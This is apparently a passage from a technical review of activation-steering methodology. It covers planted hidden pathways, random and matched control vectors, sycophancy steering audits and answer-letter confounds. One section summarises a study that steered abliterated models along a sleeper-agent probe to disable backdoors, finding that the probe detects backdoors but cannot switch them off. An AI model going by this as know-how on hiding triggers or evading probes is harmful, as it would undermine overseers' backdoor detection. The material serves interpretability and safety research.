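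Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the steered activation onto the region spanned by averages of natural class A activations, then checking whether the effect remains. Here the projection gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), with a score of 0, so it correctly removes the first success. But it gives the same result for the second steered input, whose score came from a unit that class A normally uses. The projected point is the mean of the two class A activations, yet the network does not classify it as A, so an average of natural states can also be unnatural.

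In an extended version of the network, an added context signal can favour a third class, C. A signal of 0.8 switches the first steered input from A to C. Natural activations would need a signal above 1.25 to switch to C. A researcher who tested the vector in only one context would miss this side effect.

Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the program's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, a small weight on this term reduced the distance between patched and natural activations without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, a version trained on this term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

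Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces divergence in general, not specifically the harmful kind. Its target is also an average, so it has the weakness shown by the class A example. *Learning a generative meta-model of LLM activations* (2026) instead trains a diffusion model on natural activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards the natural ones.

### A benchmark with planted pathways

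In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding their own hidden pathways to pretrained models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on choosing a singular or plural verb and on choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

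Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP block. Its output is zero unless the value along that direction exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by a small margin. The model's behaviour on those prompts is therefore unchanged, but an intervention that pushes the model slightly beyond its natural states can trigger the unit. Each configuration contains 24 such units, some of which push the model towards the answer the experimenter expects.

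The pathways differ in how they influence the model:

- Silent pathways use new units that write directly towards an answer.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread the push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

After each intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways and ran the model again. If a successful intervention then failed, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full activation patches, mean-difference vectors of various strengths and several forms of DAS, all on the residual stream.

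### Distance from natural states is a poor warning sign

An obvious way to spot a bad intervention is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success through the wrong mechanism gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine success. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

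On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Scores below 0.5 mean that interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the model's decision through a planted pathway, while changing it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

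The benchmark's design probably contributes to this, because the planted units start to respond just above the natural maximum and strongly affect the answer, while hidden pathways that arise naturally may need larger pushes. The same distances did somewhat better when the comparison included failed interventions. Nearest-neighbour distance then identified the interventions in which the planted pathways dominated with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84. Distance therefore contains some information about unusual interventions, but it does not identify which successful interventions to distrust.

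Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, was inconsistent, with an AUROC ranging from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful interventions. This matters for tools such as the one in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score answers when language models are trained. The library flags patched activations with a large Mahalanobis distance, then classifies a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is small and as pernicious if its effect is large.

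That rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit produces an unnatural state and a large effect through the correct mechanism, so applying the rule could lead a researcher to reject a sound experiment. A patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism but stays close to natural activations would not be flagged. Liu and Chen did not test reward models, but neither problem depends on the kind of model. The flag is more useful as a reason to inspect a patch than as a test of whether the patch is valid.

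### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose measuring how the altered activation affects later layers. They record the natural range of every later MLP neuron on prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention with each neuron clamped to that range, and score the divergence by how much of the answer's logit difference disappears. If the answer depends on neurons at unusual values, clamping should reduce the difference. A divergence that has no effect on later layers scores zero.

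The table shows AUROCs on the gender task among successful interventions. The last column shows results with an extra step before clamping that projects each layer's activation onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours.

| Model and pathway | Nearest neighbour | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, silent | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, in-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
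| Qwen2.5-7B, silent | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for silent, hijacking and distributed pathways in every model and on both tasks. The silent case is easy because Liu and Chen determine the correct label by switching the unit off, and clamping a unit that is normally zero has nearly the same effect.

Clamping mostly fails on in-range pathways, which are the harder test, because each neuron already lies within its natural range and there is almost nothing to clamp. With clamping, scores in the three larger models were only 0.39 to 0.70. The projection can detect some unusual combinations of activations. It raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but didn't help enough on the gender task in Qwen or GPT-2.

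The clamping test can also miss a route through attention or another token position, because it covers only MLP neurons at the final token. Self-repair complicates the test further, since later components may respond to the clamping itself. Individual results also vary. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC changed by 0.21. They therefore base their conclusions on averages over many configurations.

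### How strongly DAS prefers a shortcut

In the benchmark, Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models with planted hidden pathways, which were silent, hijacking or distributed. On the gender task, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the pathway. In Qwen with silent pathways, DAS changed the answer on 39% of examples, and 99% of those successes relied mainly on the planted units.

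On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal for singular and plural, which makes training less likely to use a shortcut. DAS selected in-range pathways much less often.

They then prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which the activations vary most, as well as the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This restricted search should fail if the excluded directions contain all of the genuine signal. On the gender task it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, and most of those successes relied on the planted pathways. On the verb task in the Pythia models, in some cases half or more of the successes did not rely on them, probably because the search found part of the genuine signal outside the excluded directions.

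In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later MLP layers. On the gender task with the three more visible kinds of pathway, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from 98.5–100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty thus steered the search towards the model's own mechanism. It could not do this in the restricted search, which excluded the genuine route. There it could make false successes rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining gender successes still used the planted pathways.

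### Rates in unmodified models

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the typical logit difference on a natural prompt. For full patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia were suspicious, and none in Qwen.

These low rates don't settle the dispute about directions in MLP hidden units, because every intervention acted on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also consider DAS safer. Clamping might not detect their GPT-2 example anyway. That patch makes the MLP block's output unusual, but the signal about name order that reaches later layers may stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce.

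In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search often succeeded when Liu and Chen excluded only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task (about 32%) were suspicious, as were 47 of 155 (about 30%) when the search excluded the top four directions. The restricted search changed the answer on only 6% of examples. All the suspicious cases occurred at the final token, after layer 20, and involved neurons that are normally active but had moved outside their usual range.

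Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because Qwen has no planted pathway to switch off, and because clamping can overstate how much a decision depends on unusual activity. The zero rates are equally hard to interpret. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used the more visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. If an unmodified model used unusual combinations of neurons whose individual activations were normal, this test would almost always miss it.

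## Random, shuffled and matched control directions

An experimenter can check whether a steering effect depends on one particular vector by adding a different vector, called a control direction, at the same place and comparing the scores. Five kinds of control direction are common, and each can rule out a different explanation of the effect.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it can rule out |
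|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Draw a random direction and give it the steering vector's length | Any push of this size would do |
| Random vector in the main subspace | Mix at random the few directions in which activations vary most | Any push along heavily used directions would do |
| Shuffled or sign-flipped vector | Repeat the steering formula on the same examples, with the labels in each pair swapped at random | The examples give an effective vector whatever the labels |
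| Reversed vector | Multiply the steering vector by −1 | The score moves the same way whichever way one pushes |
| KL-matched vector | Rescale a control until it changes predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does | The steering vector wins only because it disturbs the model more |

A vector built for a different concept is also a useful control. Shih and colleagues found that three structured vectors of the same length, one of them built for another task, all did better than their steering vector in Qwen. If they had compared it only with a random vector, they might have concluded that the steering effect was specific to that vector.

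### Why random vectors are a weak test

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any vector chosen beforehand. If we rotate the coordinates so that the steering vector points along the first axis, and rescale the random vector to length one, the cosine between the two is the random vector's first entry. The squares of its d entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each is 1/d on average. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in magnitude.

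The residual stream of Qwen3-14B has 5,120 entries, so the typical cosine between a random vector and the steering vector is 0.014. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) drew 320 random vectors for this model and measured 0.0141. In the middle 90% of draws, the angle with the steering vector was between 88.6 and 91.3 degrees. Outperforming these controls therefore shows only that a steering vector works better than vectors almost perpendicular to it.

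Random vectors also spread their length evenly over all dimensions, while a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions. Later layers may hardly respond to the other directions. The second control in the table therefore draws random vectors from the main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA).

Some steering vectors fail to beat even random controls. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones of the same size at the same layer. The metric was F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In one model, CheXOne, all three kinds of steering vector performed within or near the range of the random ones. A fixed decision threshold can explain this. Steering that raises or lowers all of a model's scores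 will move some images across the threshold, so F1 can change a lot even if the model separates sick patients from healthy ones no better than before. One vector for another model, MedGemma, beat its random controls, but the paper takes this as evidence of a real effect on the scores, not of better diagnosis.

### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so Luo and colleagues match their controls on KL divergence.

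Let v be a vector of length one and c its coefficient. The KL divergence κ between the model's predictions with and without steering is zero when c is zero, and it can never be negative. Its slope at c = 0 must therefore be zero, and for small c the quadratic term dominates:

κ ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv).

F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small push along v. The behaviour score s changes in proportion to c:

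Δs ≈ c (v · ∇s),

where the gradient ∇s points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Solving the first equation for c and putting the result into the second gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

If every vector has the same κ, only the fraction on the right differs between them, and it measures how much a vector changes behaviour for a given amount of disturbance. If the vectors have the same length instead, one can have a larger effect on behaviour because the model is more sensitive to it in general.

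Here is an invented example:

| Vector | Length | KL divergence | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| B, lengthened | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.24 |

At equal length A looks better, but it causes four times the disturbance. At equal disturbance B has the larger effect.

Luo and colleagues measured κ over 16 tokens on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, and adjusted each coefficient until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not use the behaviour scores in this search, so it could not favour any vector. But the match applies only to those prompts and that number of tokens. Vectors with equal KL divergence can differ a lot in length, so a control may push activations further from the model's natural states than the vector it is compared with.

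### The SteerCheck audit

The main experiment tested one CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The score was the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the other answer, averaged over 128 questions. The steering vector raised this score by 4.23. Luo and colleagues then ran 960 control interventions, 320 from each of three families, all matched on KL divergence. They set the pass criteria in advance but added the analysis in the table's last column afterwards.

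| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the steering vector | Adjusted p-value | Result at 0.01 | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | Pass | 0% |
| Random, within the top 8 PCA directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | Pass | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | Fail | 25.3% |

The p-values come from counting:

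p = (1 + number of controls at least as effective) / (1 + number of controls).

Because there are three families, the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three. The team first ran 100 controls per family, so even a vector that beat every control would have had an adjusted p-value of 3/101, or about 0.030, and failed at the 0.01 level. Passing requires at least 300 controls. With 320, the smallest possible adjusted value is 3/321, or 0.0093, which the first two families reached. In the sign-flipped family, four controls scored above the steering vector, giving a p-value of 5/321, or 0.0156, which the correction leaves unchanged because it is the largest of the three. That family would have passed with two or fewer controls above the vector.

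The same limit applies to smaller studies. Raj found control effects close to zero, but with 20 controls per family, an uncorrected p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. Raj therefore presents the comparison as descriptive.

The audit also tested the prompts on which steering worked worst. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects, roughly the fifth percentile, and required the steering vector to score higher than the controls on this measure. Its score was −1.50, so steering moved the model substantially in the wrong direction on at least seven questions. The vector failed against all three families of controls. About 97% of the random controls scored at least as high, presumably because weaker vectors have smaller effects in either direction. Since a vector had to pass every test, the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues had not measured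 how often this second criterion would detect a good vector, so they concluded that the effect had not been shown to be specific, rather than that it was unspecific.

The reversed vector gave a clearer result, changing the score by −3.90, against +4.23 for the original. Half the sum of these figures, 0.17, is the part of the effect that stays the same when the sign changes, so nearly all of the effect depends on which way the vector points. Raj's steering for hallucination fails this check because it raised the score in both directions.

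The random controls had an average effect of +1.12, 26.5% of the steering vector's. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so under the small-intervention formula the average should be close to zero. So the approximation is no longer accurate at this KL divergence, and a disturbance in almost any direction tends to push this model towards the "unsycophantic" answer. An experimenter who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would have counted that push as an effect of the vector.

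### Why sign-flipped vectors resemble the original

A CAA vector is the average of the differences dᵢ between paired activations. To make a sign-flipped control, the experimenter multiplies each dᵢ by +1 or −1 at random and averages again. Swapping the labels in this way should remove whatever depends on them, so Luo and colleagues had expected these controls to be the strictest test.

With 100 pairs, the signs might come out as 55 plus and 45 minus. Whatever the pairs share then shrinks to a tenth of its original size. But averaging also shrinks the parts that differ between pairs, and the experimenter then enlarges the whole vector to match the steering vector's KL divergence. This enlarges the shared part too, in either its original direction or the opposite one.

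If u is the steering vector rescaled to length one, the part of the control along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where n is the number of pairs and rms is the root mean square. The control's total length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The typical cosine between the control and the steering vector is the ratio of the two:

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not make the controls less similar to the original vector. In the main experiment, A was 0.606 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.577. The four controls that outperformed the steering vector had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it, so they were close copies of the vector they were meant to test.

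Computing A requires only the saved activations, with no extra model runs. Luo and colleagues calculated it for 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, all from the Qwen family, and simulated the sign flips for each. The share of controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering vector ranged from 15% to 48%. When that share is close to half, almost every control has a cosine of at least 0.5 to either the steering vector or its reverse, so the comparison can hardly distinguish anything.

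The p-value can still be valid despite this resemblance. Its validity depends on the assumption that, if the labels had no bearing on the effect, either member of each pair could equally well have been the positive one. This assumption is hard to verify. In the construction examples, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so the team could not check whether the wording mattered. In a later check on the structured controls, 19 of 30 tests flagged differences in the activations linked to the truth of the statement or the prompt template.

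The 960 controls also show how the effect depends on the angle. This table pools all three families:

| Cosine with the steering vector | Angle | Mean effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 152° | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 119° | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 83° | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73° | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 61° | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 4.13 | 97% |
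| 1.00 | 0° | 4.23 | 100% |

Vectors about 73 degrees away from the steering vector had nearly three quarters of its effect, and their average of 3.07 is well above the random family's 95th percentile of 2.35. A researcher who started with one of these vectors would probably have beaten the random controls too, and might have reported it as the direction for sycophancy. KL matching may contribute to this pattern. If the rest of a control lies along directions that hardly affect the predictions, the search gives the control a larger coefficient, and the part it shares with the steering vector grows almost to full size. But the families differ in more than angle, and the table covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

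### Positive controls and failed replications

A negative result means little if no vector could pass the test. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the full procedure on a behaviour where they expected steering to succeed, making a model continue English text in French. For comparison, they also steered models away from toxic language. These runs used 512 test items and 999 controls per family.

| Model | Behaviour | Mean effect | Effect near the fifth percentile | All criteria |
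|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxicity | 1.12 | −0.29 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxicity | 2.65 | 0.61 | Pass |

So a vector can pass, even on the items where it works least well. But none of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from the assumption that labels are interchangeable. The sign-flipped controls also differed here, because every block of 16 pairs had exactly eight plus and eight minus signs. An equal split cancels whatever all the pairs have in common, so these controls should resemble the steering vector less than controls with independent flips do. The passes therefore don't show that the sycophancy vector was tested fairly.

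In another calibration, the team built artificial vectors with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score and checked which exceeded the 95th percentile of all three control families. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 did, but those with a cosine of 0.15 did not. The real steering vector had a cosine of 0.154, so a vector known to be aligned with the behaviour to about the same degree would also have failed, even under this looser rule.

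The results on new data were mostly negative. The team built new vectors from one set of factual claims and tested them on 1,024 others. In Qwen, steering still raised the score by 0.37, and the reversed vector lowered it by 0.90, but steering did not reliably raise accuracy. DeepSeek met neither criterion, and in Gemma 3 27B the score moved slightly in the wrong direction. No model passed all the specificity tests.

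Luo and colleagues then applied the Qwen and DeepSeek vectors to 64 facts, each in a version where the user was wrong and a version where the user was right. They used two scores per model, and steering improved the score for wrong users in all four cases. In three of them it also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right, which suggests that steering made it contradict users in general. In the fourth case, Qwen with complete answer choices, the score for correct users held up, but accuracy with wrong users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%. Testing the reversed vector could not have exposed this problem, because reversing a vector that makes the model contradict everyone would make it agree with everyone.

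Three human raters also judged free-text answers. With steering, the share of DeepSeek's answers that gave mistaken users the correct fact rose by 17 percentage points. In Qwen the rise was 1.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen was the model where the controlled score had carried over to new data, so success on that score did not predict success in free-text answers.

### A backdoor probe no better than random

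*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used random controls in a study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. More than 9,000 models on the Hugging Face website are labelled "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Anyone who uploads such a model could also add a backdoor, and its users would have no easy way to tell.

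Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took their steering direction from a probe, a direction in activation space used to read a property of the model's state. Anthropic had described the probe in the post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* as a way to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. The team rebuilt it from the six questions in that post.

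Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, which shows that steering could affect these backdoors and that the experiment could detect the effect. This direction is of little use as a defence, because the user of a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

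A direction can be good for detecting a behaviour and useless for changing it. Detection only requires activations along the direction to differ between the two kinds of situation, whereas steering works only if later layers respond to the direction. The disconnected part of Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction was an extreme case, because activations along it differed between prompts but had no effect on later layers. Anthropic suspected that its probe signal was so clear partly because of how it had inserted the backdoors. If so, the direction might be less informative in models that acquired backdoors in another way.

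### When many vectors give the same behaviour

The SteerCheck results suggest that quite different vectors can have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable because infinitely many other vectors would produce the same outputs as a given steering vector. In statistical terms, they argue that the vector is not identifiable, meaning that the observations cannot single out one value for it.

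For a small push, the logits change approximately in proportion to it:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of every logit to every entry of the activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same result as steering with v. The same holds for any multiple of v₀. In a toy model with three-number activations and outputs that depend only on the first two, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) are interchangeable.

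Venkatesh and Kurapath list three assumptions: the later layers are smooth enough for the linear approximation, the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and at least some pushes affect the output. These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable v₀ exists. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has entries, so J can respond to every direction at least slightly. They argue from earlier research that J is effectively insensitive to many directions, which is plausible, but then the outputs would be only nearly identical.

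The vector v₀ must also have no effect on any prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. After the last layer, for example, scaling up the activation leaves the logits unchanged because the final normalisation removes the change. The activation's direction differs between prompts, so no fixed steering vector can match it on all of them. The paper acknowledges that its argument requires the prompts to share the same insensitive directions. The linear approximation also fails at high steering strengths.

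A second argument does not rely on the approximation. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged but changes the entries of the steering vector. However, this creates a different model with the same behaviour, and Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that the argument does not produce alternative vectors for a model with fixed weights.

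One set of experiments steered Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B towards formality, politeness and humour. Each trait had a mean-difference vector built from 50 pairs of prompts, and a second version with a random perpendicular vector mixed in. On 100 new prompts, the scores for the two versions differed on average by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. The random perpendicular vectors alone scored 96–101% as high as the mean-difference vectors.

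That last figure undermines the conclusion. Nearly every random vector is perpendicular to the steering vector, so the experiment amounts to a random control, and the steering vectors failed it. Most likely, either steering had little effect or the score, which counts things such as formal and informal words, was too crude to detect it. If unsteered answers scored 0.80 and steered answers 0.82, for example, a vector that did nothing would reach 98% of the steered score.

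A comparison of the logits has a similar problem. Adding an equally long perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the logits by 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath take ratios below 1 as support for their theory. But the first change moves the activation by one vector length and the second by √2 lengths, so distance alone predicts a ratio of about 0.71, close to the 0.70 average of the six measured ratios.

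The paper also repeated the comparison with other topics and kinds of text. In all 24 conditions, including those with the original kind of prompt, the differences were between 0.21 and 0.63 standard deviations, above the 0.2 limit the paper had set for calling two vectors equivalent. A weaker version of the theoretical point still holds. If a model responds weakly to some directions on all relevant prompts, we cannot tell from its behaviour alone how much of those directions belongs in the steering vector. SteerCheck's table of angles is better evidence for this than the experiments designed to show it.

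### What passing every control leaves unproved

If a vector beats all the controls at matched KL divergence and with enough draws, its effect depends on its direction and on the labels. But many properties of a dataset can correlate with its labels. If every wanted answer begins with "No", a vector that promotes the word "No" can pass every test in this section without representing honesty or independence of mind. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found such a case, in which effects far above those of random vectors of equal length disappeared when the answer letters were reversed.

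The controls also can't show that the vector is the only one that works, or that it represents a single concept. Hewitt's vector produces four unrelated tasks, each at a different strength. At any one of those strengths, it might well beat random vectors on the corresponding task, but the comparison wouldn't reveal the other three.

Comparisons with control vectors also don't show how a steering vector works. Llama's translation vector outperformed its controls without recreating the model's natural state. Shih and colleagues also tested whether steering starts a process that continues without the vector. Across two models and four word tasks, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when they waited until layers where the control vectors had also begun to change the answer,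 so they found no sign that the model had quickly turned the added vector into a lasting representation of the task.

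## Whether the score measures the intended behaviour

Control directions cannot reveal a flawed score, because the experimenter scores them the same way as the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that most evaluations of steering use multiple-choice tests, where this problem is clearest.

### When the vector learns an answer letter

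Multiple-choice tests are popular because they need only one token from the model and nobody has to score free text. But if the target answer has the same letter in every example used to compute a steering vector, the vector encodes the letter as well as the judgement, and a test with the same lettering cannot distinguish their effects.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026) separates a label's meaning from its letter by keeping the steering vector fixed and moving the labels to other letters. The researchers used pairs of social situations from NormBank, a dataset that labels each situation taboo, normal or expected. The situations in a pair differ only in a detail. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The prompts listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. For each pair of labels, the researchers computed the steering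 vector as the average difference between activations at the last token before the answer. They then added 0.8 times this vector at the same position, about three quarters of the way through each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

They then tested each vector on new situations, using the original lettering and the five other ways of assigning letters to the labels, and calculated two effects from the same runs. The old-letter effect is how much steering raises the log probability of the letter that originally stood for the target label, relative to the letter that originally stood for the label it steers away from. The meaning effect is the same quantity for the letters that stand for those labels now. Both are averages over the models and label pairs, minus the effect of random vectors of equal length.

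| A | B | C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

For the vector that steers from taboo to expected, the original prompts labelled "expected" as C and "taboo" as A, so the old-letter effect compares C with A. In the second row, "expected" is A and "taboo" is B, so the meaning effect compares A with B. Over all the vectors, steering multiplies the odds of the old target letter by about 20 (an old-letter effect of 3.00) and lowers the odds of the intended label by about 28% (a meaning effect of −0.33). A researcher who tested only the original lettering would therefore have reported a strong vector for social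 norms.

A vector that only shifts answer letters can produce a negative score, so the negative number does not mean that steering reversed the model's judgement. Suppose a vector only raises the old target letter by 1.5 and lowers the other old letter by 1.5. In this row, the taboo-to-expected vector would then lower A and leave B unchanged, giving a meaning effect of −1.5, as would the vectors for the other two label pairs. The measured effect of −0.33 is higher, so the real vectors probably also encoded some meaning, though too little to outweigh the letter effect. In the last three rows, which each swap two labels, a letter-only vector would average zero, and the measured values range from 0.02 to 2.18.

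In all these prompts A was on the first line and C on the last, so the vector's effect might have depended on the line rather than the letter. The team therefore tested 108 conditions, combining the six label assignments with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six orders of the lines. They treated C, Z and 3 as equivalent because each comes third in its set. The effect depended more on the symbol than on the line in every model. It also depended more on the symbol than on the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the effect of meaning was larger (2.20 against 1.55). Changing the symbols weakened the effect considerably. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, so most of it was specific to the letters A, B and C.

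Confusion about the changing letters does not explain the result. Unsteered accuracy was only 47–51%, compared with 33% for guessing, but the symbol still outweighed the meaning on the 309 pairs that a model solved under all six letterings.

### The part of the vector that picks the letter

To find out which part of the vector was responsible, the team calculated gradients of the logit differences between the answer letters. These gradients point in the directions where a small push most changes the choice of letter. Between 4 and 16 directions per model were enough to capture at least 90% of the gradients' squared length on validation prompts. The team then split each steering vector into the part along these directions and the remainder.

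The letter part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length, or about 39% of its length, but kept 96.3% of the old-letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Random vectors of the same length as the letter part, drawn from the same few directions, had very little effect, so the vector's exact direction among them mattered. Deleting the letter part would leave a vector with almost no effect on the letter or the meaning, since the remainder's meaning effect was 0.006 on a probability scale, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector.

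The results depended heavily on the depth of the hook. With vectors of matched length, the meaning effect was larger than the old-letter effect halfway through the models but smaller at later layers. CAA usually acts earlier than the three-quarter point. When Raj selected layers by behaviour alone, the best were at 35–52% of the depth in three models and at 63–70% in Qwen. The NormBank figures may therefore overstate the problem for a typical CAA experiment.

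The meaning effect was larger than the old-letter effect on only one task, Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good. The average meaning effect there was positive and larger under all five new letterings. Depth might also explain this result, because the team steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the model for this task. The situations also did not come in matched pairs. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the team steered at the later layers again, and the old-letter effect was larger in every model except Qwen.

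Published CAA vectors seem less vulnerable to the effect of the answer letter. Swapping A and B in the original hallucination and refusal questions left the Llama 2 vectors with 94–110% of their effect. A dataset that spreads the target answers over both letters largely cancels the letter's contribution.

The obvious remedy is to vary the letters while building the vector. For NormBank, the researchers averaged the vectors from all six assignments of letters to labels and rescaled the result to the original vector's length. The new vector had a smaller effect with the original letters (1.26 instead of 4.62) but a larger one when the model answered with the label words (3.91 instead of 2.85). In Mistral, the effect was still slightly larger with letters than with words. In their study of attention during steering, Luo and colleagues took the simpler precaution of putting the true and false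 answers in random order and averaging over three random assignments.

A vector that follows meaning may still not improve the model's judgement. If it makes "expected" more likely for both the chef and the engineer, the score for "expected" rises, but the model is no better at distinguishing the two cases. The NormBank team checked how often the model ranked such pairs correctly. Compared with random vectors, steering lowered this rate slightly in all four answer formats, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

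### Multiple choice against free text

The same team applied the published CAA vectors to open-ended questions and compared the results with the multiple-choice scores. Three language models rated each free-text answer from 0 to 10, and the table reports the median rating. The two columns are on different scales, so only the signs and clear zeros are comparable.

| Behaviour | Model | Effect in multiple choice | Effect in free text |
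|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Hallucination | Llama 2 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

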